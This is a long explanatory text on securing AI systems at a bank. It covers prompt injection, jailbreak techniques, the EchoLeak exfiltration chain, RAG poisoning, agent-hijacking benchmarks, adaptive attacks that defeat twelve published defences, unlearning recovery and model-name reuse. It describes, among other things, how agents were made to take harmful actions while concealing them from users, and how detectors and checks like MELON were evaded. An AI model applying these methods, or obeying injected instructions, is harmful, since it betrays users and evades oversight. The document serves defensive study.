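Prompt injection works because the assistant's instructions and the emails it reads reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, and they only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email.

Vassilev and colleagues compared this flaw to SQL injection. Suppose a bank clerk searches for customers by typing a name into a web form, and the software puts the name between quotation marks in a database command. An attacker can type a quotation mark followed by his own command. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the software sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately.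 The database interprets the command before it handles the name, so it treats anything the attacker types as a name to search for.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He worries that web developers who accept the comparison will expect a similar fix, when language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. He prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, an older term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

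The comparison explains how the attacks arise, since in both cases software joins trusted and untrusted text. But it is a poor guide to fixing them, and better models might not change that. A programmer knows in advance that a customer's name is never a command. The loan officer, however, may ask her assistant to do whatever her manager requests by email, so whether a sentence in an email counts as an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the loan officer wants. A model with a separate input for data would still have to work that out. David C's argument is based on how current models work, and he claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix the flaw properly.

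### Families of jailbreak

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and jailbreaks exploit gaps in that training. NIST's taxonomy divides handwritten jailbreaks into two families. Attacks based on competing objectives exploit conflicts between objectives the model was trained on. Training rewards a model for following instructions about style, role or opening words, so the attacker uses such instructions to make a refusal less likely. Attacks based on mismatched generalisation put the request into a form, such as a cipher or a less common language, that the model learned to read in pre-training but that rarely appeared in safety training.

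Attackers can also search for jailbreaks by computer. They pick an opening a that signals agreement, and look for a string of tokens s to add to the request r that solves:

maximise ln p(a | r, s) over all strings s of a given length.

This resembles the search for adversarial images, but gradients are a much poorer guide because an attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can brighten a pixel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of only 20 tokens. Such strings often look like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch them unless the attacker also requires the string to read naturally.

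An attacker who can only send queries may use one language model to write prompts and another to score the answers, then feed the scores back to the first. Some automated attacks spread a harmful request over a conversation that begins harmlessly, so no single message looks suspicious.

Developers respond with several layers of defence. OpenAI combines trained refusals with misuse classifiers and later detection outside the conversation. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that use the model's internal activations. Another method, SmoothLLM, adapts ideas from randomized smoothing. It runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. This multiplies the computation, and the altered prompts can make the answers worse.

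### From an email to a leaked file

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at the firm Aim Security had found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the attack went roughly as follows:

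1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. He words them as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a subject that the email seems to cover. The search system fetches the email along with the company's own documents.
3. The model follows the email. It picks out sensitive information from the other material and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
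4. Copilot's software normally removes links to outside sites, but it misses this one because the link is in an unusual format.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address and the information in it over the internet. The browser accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through an approved Microsoft service that passes it on to his server.

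Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is a demonstrated weakness with no known theft. The model's mistake in step 3 would have leaked nothing if the browser had refused to load the image. Three months earlier, NIST's report had described image loading as a possible route for leaks.

### Planted documents

Copilot treated the attacker's email as another document to search. An attacker who can add documents to such a collection may not need to include instructions in them. Many search systems convert each document and question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then fetch the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A planted document therefore has to resemble the question closely enough for the system to fetch it, and its text has to lead the model to the attacker's answer.

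An attacker could add a page to the bank's help files that repeats a common question about disputed payments and gives a false phone number for the fraud team. NIST cites PoisonedRAG, which targets the answers to chosen questions in this way, and Phantom, which can serve several of the attacker's aims with one planted document. A filter that looks for commands would miss the false number because the page contains only a false statement. Controlling who can add documents and recording where each came from would protect the bank better.

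Indirect injections can also spread. An instruction in an email might make an assistant send the same email to everyone in the user's address book, and the recipients' assistants would then do the same.

### Measuring how easily agents are hijacked

AgentDojo, a public test from researchers at ETH Zurich, gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters data containing instructions for a malicious one. In January 2025 NIST's AI centre, now known as CAISI, published tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

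CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the same model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and the strongest of these succeeded in 81% of cases on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting an agent works in.

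CAISI recommends looking at each malicious task separately, because averages can hide the most serious risks. The average success rate across five tasks was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The agent would often download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that a later evaluation found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition, which was far larger than the AgentDojo tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 271,588 attack attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer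 screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an email assistant might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though contestants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. A model's general ability correlated only weakly with its resistance to attack, and with only 13 models, that correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

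Dziemian and colleagues then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, but no attack that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A supplier that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore learn little about the strong model's weaknesses. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

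The contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a criminal would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues go too far, though, in concluding that their rates are an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. More skilled attackers, or the same ones with more time, might have succeeded more often. Most of the models also ran with their extended reasoning switched off, which may have raised or lowered the rates.

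### One attempt and many

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, an attacker would succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table compares this formula with measured results. The first row comes from CAISI's five malicious tasks. The other rows come from tests of Anthropic's Claude models, reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026).

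| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
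| Opus 5, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Rows are comparable only where they use the same test. In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much weaker than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in 10 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 90. Its average success rate on one attempt is 5%. After 10 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the 10 weak scenarios and none of the others, so the success rate is 10%, while the formula predicts 40%.

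The rate after many attempts is therefore closer to the share of situations that a persistent attacker can break. That is more useful to the bank than the rate for a single attempt, because an attacker who finds a weak spot will keep using it. Trying again usually takes only another email. He can also send the same email to many people. At 0.2% per attempt, a message that reached 10,000 assistants would be expected to hijack 20 of them, whether or not the attempts were independent. But failed attempts leave traces that can help the bank. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine his attack and may reveal himself in the process.

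An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, VentureBeat reports. When the model operated a screen, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them. A bank that read only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk of using an assistant that operates a browser.

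Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better in browsers. No attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, the model could still be vulnerable in about 2% of situations, and attackers do not choose situations at random. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the most resistant model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% after 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

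The improvement on the benchmark is probably real, but it may overstate resistance to new attacks. Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that succeeded against their own models in its competition, to help them make later models more robust. If a developer trained on those attacks, its new model would do better on a benchmark containing similar ones than against unfamiliar attacks. In the AgentDojo tests, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% once testers wrote attacks for the specific model they were testing.

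### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues did the same to published defences. They chose 12, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, and picked an attack suited to the design of each. Every automated attack repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the best to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the best prompts. In another, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the model that writes the prompts. More than 500 people also competed to break defences by hand.

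| Approach | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or marking the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

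Developers can train a model to give the owner's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over any in a fetched document. MetaSecAlign trains a model to resist injected instructions. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against it only 2% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks on defences of this type mostly imitated text from the system's owner, the source the model had learned to trust. Gray Swan's competition also included a MetaSecAlign model, in a group of open-weight models that Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

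Marking text requires no training. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences. One adaptive attack got past Prompt Sandwiching by describing the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, a claim that the repeated request did not contradict.

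A detector is a separate classifier that inspects a model's inputs or outputs. Attacks that got past detectors often looked like routine office notes, such as a policy requiring staff to delete a file after moving a meeting. A detector strict enough to block these would also block many genuine notes. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one useful layer of defense, because detectors stop careless attackers. In the automated tests, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a bank can keep from outsiders.

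MELON's hidden check runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, instructions in the material probably caused it, rather than the user's request. An attack written without knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time. When an attacker who knew about it added a note telling the model to ignore the attack's instructions if it was only summarising, the rate rose to 95%.

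On a subset of the tests, the human contestants together broke every scenario, while the automated search broke 69%. The results show that the original near-zero figures were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. It is unclear whether an ordinary criminal could manage the attacks, because Nasr's group did not try to measure how expensive they were.

Developers have not disputed the general point. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Model Armor is a Google product. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's tests suggest that layers of defence can reduce the risk considerably. When an adaptive attacker made 100 attempts in each browser environment, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without added safeguards, and 1.4% succeeded with Anthropic's improved safeguards.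 These are rates per attack, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded may have been much higher. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

All 12 defences are meant to stop the model from following the attacker's instructions or to detect when it does. A bank can also limit the damage if they fail. David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software that a prompt cannot override.

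He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. Once the loan officer's assistant opened a stranger's email, it could not send mail or read other messages until it started a new task. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant that answers customers' letters, because the assistant has to read the letter and look up payments in the same task. The bank could let it see only the payments of the customer who wrote.

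Requiring a person's approval also limits what a hijacked agent can do, but only if the person can see what she is approving. The winning attacks in Gray Swan's competition hid the harmful action from the user, and a hijacked assistant could describe a transfer to a thief as a routine refund. The approval screen should take the recipient and amount directly from the tool call, never from the model's description.

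Stronger designs keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. David C describes work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Suppose the loan officer asks her assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email. One model, which sees her request but not the email, writes a plan to find the amount and pay it to the supplier's account on file. A second model reads the email but has no tools and may return only a number. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a number, then carries out the plan.

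This design is the closest agents come to a parameterised query, because the steps are fixed before the untrusted text arrives. An instruction in the email to forward the mailbox can't add a step. The email can still state a false amount, so the bank also needs a limit on payments or a check against the original order. The design also can't handle a request to do whatever the manager's email asks, because the email would then have to determine the steps.

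Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach called information-flow control, in which software labels data by its origin and blocks actions that the labels don't permit. PYMNTS says it prevents indirect injection deterministically, meaning the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. That can hold only for actions that the labels and rules cover, and only if the rules are correct.

### Assuming that injection will succeed

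Because existing defences are weak, NIST's report likewise suggests that designers assume a model exposed to malicious text can and will produce malicious output, and build the rest of the system accordingly. In January 2026 NIST asked the public for information on securing agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed giving agents only the privileges they need among the measures that organisations had begun to use.

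The advice was easier to defend when a new attack could hijack a leading model four times out of five. At Opus 5's rates, a company might reasonably let an assistant summarise public news without separate models or approval screens, because a rare failure would do little harm. Strict limits also have drawbacks. Staff who must approve every action will start approving without reading, and an assistant that loses its tools whenever it opens an email may not be worth having.

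The advice still holds for the bank because its agent can move money, attackers can try as often as they like, and a good benchmark score does not show which attack will work next month. Limits outside the model also remain useful if the bank switches to a weaker model or the supplier's tests missed something. The bank can use them to restrict payments, outgoing mail and access to other customers' records while leaving the assistant free to read and draft.

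These limits do not protect the loan officer from a false summary. An email could cause even an assistant with no tools to tell her that an applicant's income has been verified, and she might then approve the loan herself. For decisions like that, she has to check the original documents. If the bank doesn't have time for this or can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model, according to David C.

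## Updating, retiring and disposing of AI systems

A bank that uses an AI assistant will eventually change the model inside it, or have to shut the assistant down properly if it decides the assistant isn't worth the risk. NIST's taxonomy has no separate class for attacks on updating or retirement, because it divides attacks between training and deployment. Most attacks at these stages still fit the taxonomy. Tampering with the data for a monthly retraining is still data poisoning, and copying weights from a retired server is still stealing weights. But a few attacks work only because somebody has changed a model, deleted data from it or given up its name, and these fit the taxonomy badly.

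### Models that keep learning

All three real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involved models that kept learning after release. One was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and updated in real time from its conversations. Users taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. Because a conversation could change the bot immediately, nobody had a chance to check what it had learned.

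Accounts of the attacks on Gmail's spam filter differ. Vassilev and colleagues write that attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the filter at about the time of the Tay incident. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". The two accounts may describe separate campaigns, and neither measures how much extra spam got through. An attacker may not need to control much of the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages, and could also stop a victim from receiving a particular email.

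In the VirusTotal case, someone used a tool that rewrites a program's code to turn one ransomware sample into many variants, then uploaded them within a short time. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, investigators at McAfee noticed that the files all had the same compile time and that their code was 74% to 98% similar. MITRE's original record, *added VirusTotal case-study*, reports that several security vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware family, although most would not run. The vendors therefore flagged broken files rather than letting working ransomware through. AVID does not give a motive for the uploads.

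Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data. He also suggests keeping a fixed set of examples that each new version must classify correctly before launch. This test catches general damage to the model but would miss a backdoor unless one of the examples contained its trigger.

His other check is to run the old and new versions on the same traffic. Suppose the bank does this for a week, and its two classifiers disagree on 400 of 100,000 payments. If 300 of those went to one small shop and only the new classifier would approve them, an analyst should check that shop's labels before the launch. An attacker who works slowly can keep each version similar to the last, so the bank should also compare the new classifier with one from a year ago. Some differences will come from changes in fraud rather than from an attack.

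### Testing again after a change

A security test gives evidence about one combination of model, instructions, tools and documents. If the bank changes any of them, the new combination is untested.

Test results for an old model are weak evidence of how well its replacement will resist attack. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had succeeded against one model worked on others between 0% and 81% of the time. Changing the system prompt can matter as much as changing the model. If the bank adds the sentence "deal with every request in the letter", an injected instruction that used to fail may start to succeed, even though no code has changed.

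A new tool may make prompt injections far more harmful even if their success rate stays the same. An injection can make an assistant that only summarises letters mislead the loan officer, but if the assistant can also send email, the injection can make it leak the letters. Tools are often dangerous in pairs, such as one that reads private files and one that contacts the outside world. Adding an eleventh tool to a system creates ten new pairs, so testing that tool alone would miss most of what it makes possible.

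The bank can't hire attackers after every change, but it could rerun a fixed set of attacks after small changes and pay for new attacks when it replaces the model or adds a powerful tool. The fixed set will make the system look more secure than it is, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed. If the bank uses a supplier's model, it also needs the supplier to announce changes, because a supplier can replace a model without changing its name.

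### What remains after the service stops

Microsoft confirmed on 25 March 2016 that it had taken its chatbot Tay offline. Five days later, the company accidentally put it back on Twitter during testing, and Tay began posting again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft had stopped the service but kept everything needed to restart it, as most organisations do.

| What remains | What an attacker can do with it |
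|---|---|
| Weights | Query the model without limit and practise attacks on its successor |
| Fine-tuned copies | Extract text from the customers' letters used in fine-tuning |
| Training data | Read it |
| Embeddings | Work out what the original documents were about |
| Logs | Read customers' conversations and learn which attacks nearly worked |
| Credentials | Enter systems that are still running |
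| Public names | Publish a malicious replacement that other people's software downloads |

A thief could use the bank's retired fraud classifier as a stand-in for the new one to develop payments that get past it, or use the retired classifier for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in its training data.

Fine-tuned copies are easy to overlook. Developers often store the changes from fine-tuning in a small separate file, called an adapter, instead of altering the original model. If the original is public, anyone who finds the adapter can download the original and rebuild the fine-tuned model. Trend Micro, a security vendor, found 1,453 AI models in the container registries (stores of packaged software) it studied. The count isn't specific to retired systems, but a copy can remain in a registry after its service is shut down.

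Staff may delete documents but keep their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system compares to find documents, because the numbers look meaningless. But an attacker with access to the index of embeddings and the same embedding model can convert a guess, such as "the customer has missed three mortgage payments", into numbers and check whether anything in the index is close to it. A bank should therefore protect the index as carefully as the documents.

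### Reusing a deleted model's name

Hugging Face is a public repository where developers share models, each with a name in the form Author/ModelName. Many programs download models by that name alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed how an attacker can exploit this after an author leaves. The two work for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attack runs as follows:

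1. An organisation publishes a model, and other developers write its name into their software.
2. The organisation deletes its account. Hugging Face returns the author name to the pool of available names.
3. The attacker registers the author name and uploads a malicious model under the old model name.
4. The other developers' software asks for the model as before and receives the attacker's version.

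Between the second and third steps, the software fails with a "not found" error, which might alert someone. If the organisation first transfers the model to a new owner, for example after a merger, this error doesn't appear, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and requests go to the attacker's model instead.

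Saraf and Balassiano found models listed under abandoned author names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, they registered one of these names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own machine. When they deployed the model through the service, the code ran and gave them control of the environment hosting it. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure they got the permissions of the hosting endpoint, which gave them initial access to a customer's systems. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, also offered several models under names that anyone could claim, as did thousands of open-source projects.

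After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an author and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. Their report describes their own demonstrations but no criminal use of the technique.

They recommend three precautions to developers. The first is to pin each model to a commit, which identifies an exact version. An attacker's new repository won't contain that commit, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. The second is to copy the model to the company's own storage after checking it, which also keeps it available if the author disappears. The third is to search code, including comments and default settings, for names that others can now register.

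This attack resembles buying expired domains to poison an image dataset, because in both cases the victim trusts a name that has changed hands. NIST's taxonomy has a category for models poisoned by a supplier, but here the original supplier only gave up the account, and could have prevented the attack by keeping it.

### Removing data from a trained model

Sometimes the bank has to remove one customer's records but keep the model. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen records from a model already trained on them.

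Exact unlearning trains the model again on D without F, either from scratch or from a version saved before F arrived. Approximate unlearning starts from the finished weights and adjusts them until the model behaves as though it had never seen F. One simple method looks for weights that minimise

average loss on the remaining data − λ × average loss on F,

where λ sets how strongly the method pushes the model to do badly on F. This takes much less computation than retraining, but Vassilev and colleagues note that exact methods offer stronger privacy.

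Exact unlearning is probably practical for the bank. It used its customers' letters only in fine-tuning, so it can go back to the model it downloaded and fine-tune again without the letter in question. A developer that has to remove a document from pre-training would have to repeat most of an enormous training run, so nearly all research on unlearning in language models concerns approximate methods.

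Several experiments have recovered data that these methods had supposedly removed, most easily by rounding the weights. Approximate unlearning tends to change each weight very little. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, and the bank then rounds all weights to the nearest 0.1. Both values become 0.3, which undoes the change. A weight close to a rounding boundary might still cross it, but if weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of a thousandth of a step moves only about one weight in a thousand across. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that with 4-bit rounding, which allows 16 values, more than 99.9% of weights ended up where they would have been without unlearning. In some settings, over 80% of the forgotten knowledge came back.

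In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Models that had passed an audit at 16-bit precision recovered forgotten content when rounded to 4 bits, but finer rounding to 8 bits did not have this effect. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding. An auditor who checks only the 16-bit model may therefore certify it even though the 4-bit version in service can recover the forgotten content.

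Other researchers report better results for their own methods. The method in *KUDA* (2026) showed no evident recovery after 4-bit or 8-bit rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports more mixed results. On a test using news articles, the model's score for word-for-word memorisation rose by 4.69 points to 5.79 after 4-bit rounding, and its score for remembered facts rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. On a test using books, both scores fell. Khan and Sohel's negative finding covers only the methods they tried, so a durable method may well exist. But developers testing their own method have the same incentive to stop early as those testing their own defence against evasion.

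Besides rounding, prompts and retraining can also reveal knowledge that remains after unlearning. In *KUDA*'s tests, specially designed prompts brought back knowledge that an established method, RMU, had removed. The model then answered more accurately than one retrained without the data, so it can't just have been guessing. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes a relearning test, in which the forgotten material is split in two and the model is trained on one part and questioned about the other. If the bank had removed 100 letters, it could retrain the model on 20 and check for the contents of the other 80. It would need to run the same test on a model that had never seen any of the letters, because similar letters share much of their wording.

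### Attacks that need a deletion

Removing data from a model can reveal that data to an attacker who has both the old and new versions, because the differences between them point to the missing records. Retraining from scratch, a form of exact unlearning, doesn't prevent this. *TRACE* (2026), which studies the reconstruction of text after approximate unlearning, cites a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues on extracting data even after exact unlearning. The bank therefore has to destroy the old version as well as train the new one.

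An attacker might also use a deletion request to plant a backdoor. Suppose a thief gets two sets of payments to a certain shop into the training data, one that trains the classifier to treat the shop as safe and one that trains it not to. The two sets cancel out, and the model passes its tests. The thief then asks the bank to delete the second set, perhaps under a privacy law, and the bank's unlearning procedure activates the backdoor. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites several papers on backdoors that work through unlearning. This is the nearest thing to a new class of attack at this stage of the life cycle, because NIST defines control of training data as inserting or modifying examples, and this attack depends on removing them. The bank can protect itself by testing the model after each deletion, as it would after any other retraining.

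### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it, add filters or switch it off for everyone. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can delete its own download page but cannot delete other people's copies or the fine-tuned and quantized versions they have made. A safer version reaches only those who choose to install it, and an attacker will keep the old one. If the new version differs only because the developer removed some dangerous or private text, publishing it also lets anyone compare the two to look for what was removed.

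This permanence has advantages for honest users. A bank with its own copy of an open model can keep using and testing it after the supplier stops supporting it, whereas a hosted model can change or be withdrawn. But unlike with a hosted model, the developer can't repair the copies that others have downloaded. Any check for memorised personal data or dangerous abilities therefore has to come before publication. The bank should never publish an assistant that it has fine-tuned on customers' letters, because the model may have memorised personal data from them.

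### Retiring the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank's assistant runs on an open model that the bank fine-tuned on 4,000 letters and rounded to 4 bits. The assistant has a document index and tools for payments and email, and the bank once published a harmless demonstration model on Hugging Face. European and British guidance addresses disposal, but the steps below are ordered according to the attacks. The step on the Hugging Face account defends against an attack that researchers have carried out. The steps on embeddings, logs and credentials are based on what the files contain and on ordinary security practice, not on experiments with retired assistants.

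1. **List every copy.** Include the full-precision and rounded weights, adapters, backups, test servers, registries and staff laptops.
2. **Decide what to keep.** The bank may need some records by law, and it can't trace a poisoning attack that comes to light later if it has destroyed the training examples. Whatever it keeps needs an owner, encryption and a deletion date.
3. **Revoke the credentials, then try them.** Deleting the file that contains a key does not disable the key, as LiteLLM found. The payment and email systems should reject every one.
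4. **Stop the service and remove the means of restarting it.** Scheduled jobs and test scripts can bring a model back, as happened with Tay.
5. **Delete the fine-tuned weights and adapters.** The bank can ignore the original open model, because anyone can download it. If backups are hard to edit but encrypted, destroying the encryption key makes the copies unreadable.
6. **Delete the letters, the index and the embeddings together.** Any one of them can reveal what was in the others.
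7. **Cut the logs down.** Investigators may need times, tool calls and failed attacks for a while, but they rarely need every customer's full conversation.
8. **Keep the Hugging Face account.** The bank can take down the demonstration model, but if it deletes the account, a stranger can claim the name.
9. **Write to suppliers.** If another company did the fine-tuning or stored the logs, the bank should ask for written confirmation of deletion. It usually has no way to check the answer, so it should have settled this in the contract before handing over the first letter.

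## NIST's guidance on controls and incidents

Staff can carry out and check the steps for retiring the bank's assistant. NIST's taxonomy contains no such steps, because its purpose is to name attacks. NIST has been writing other documents on what organisations should do about those attacks, but several are still drafts.

### Four kinds of guidance

Suppose someone tampers with the labels on the bank's payments. A taxonomy names the attack, so the bank and its suppliers know they are discussing the same thing. An outcome is a condition the bank wants to reach by whatever method it chooses, such as knowing which outside data its classifier depends on. A control is a safeguard that helps the bank reach an outcome and that an assessor can inspect, such as a rule that only four named people may edit labels. An incident procedure sets out what staff should do once they discover the tampering, which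 here is to stop retraining, copy the labels as evidence, and put last month's classifier back into service.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that lists 106 outcomes, and SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of controls. Both cover computer systems of every kind. The Cyber AI Profile applies the Framework to AI, and a planned series of control overlays will do the same with SP 800-53.

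NIST's guidance on incident response is SP 800-61, which Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces back to a 1991 publication. The third revision, finished in April 2025, recommends how to build incident response into an organisation's wider management of cyber risk (NIST, 2025), so a bank would still have to write its own procedure. *AI Incident Response* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, comes closer to a procedure and includes a playbook for poisoned training data.

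Two more NIST documents are for developers. SP 800-218A adds to NIST's guide to secure software development. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it identifies both the parts of a model that matter most for security and good practices for protecting them. AI 800-1 deals with misuse of "dual-use" foundation models, whose abilities could also be used to do serious harm. Both documents consist of practices, which are more specific than outcomes but less specific than controls. NIST wants to map the controls in SP 800-53 to both documents if it has the resources.

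| Document | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2e2025 | Names for attacks | Final, March 2025 |
| SP 800-218A | Practices for secure development | Final |
| AI 800-1 | Practices for limiting misuse | Draft |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Outcomes, with priorities | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Controls | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 |
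| SP 800-61r3 | Recommendations on incidents of all kinds | Final, April 2025; AI update planned |

NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still calls AI 800-1 a draft.

### The Cyber AI Profile

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three areas. "Secure" means protecting AI systems, "Defend" means using AI to defend computer networks, and "Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI. For each of the Framework's outcomes, they propose a priority from 1 to 3 in each area. A 3 means "foundational", which they say does not mean unimportant. They call the ratings subjective and expect organisations to adjust them.

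Only Secure concerns attacks on the bank's own models. Megas and colleagues write that standard cybersecurity practices apply to many outcomes in this area. The bank can therefore leave those outcomes to its existing security team.

Megas and colleagues' draft is an early one. NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026 and planned to use them in an "initial public draft". The document history on NIST's web page for the draft lists only the version of 16 December 2025.

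### The control overlays

An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adjusted to one kind of system. It can reword a control, explain how to apply it, or fill in a value that the catalogue leaves open. NIST has proposed overlays for five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as the bank's assistant before it has any tools;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as the fraud classifier;
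- using a single agent, such as the assistant once it can freeze cards;
- using several agents that work together;
- developing AI, which would apply to the company that trained the assistant's model.

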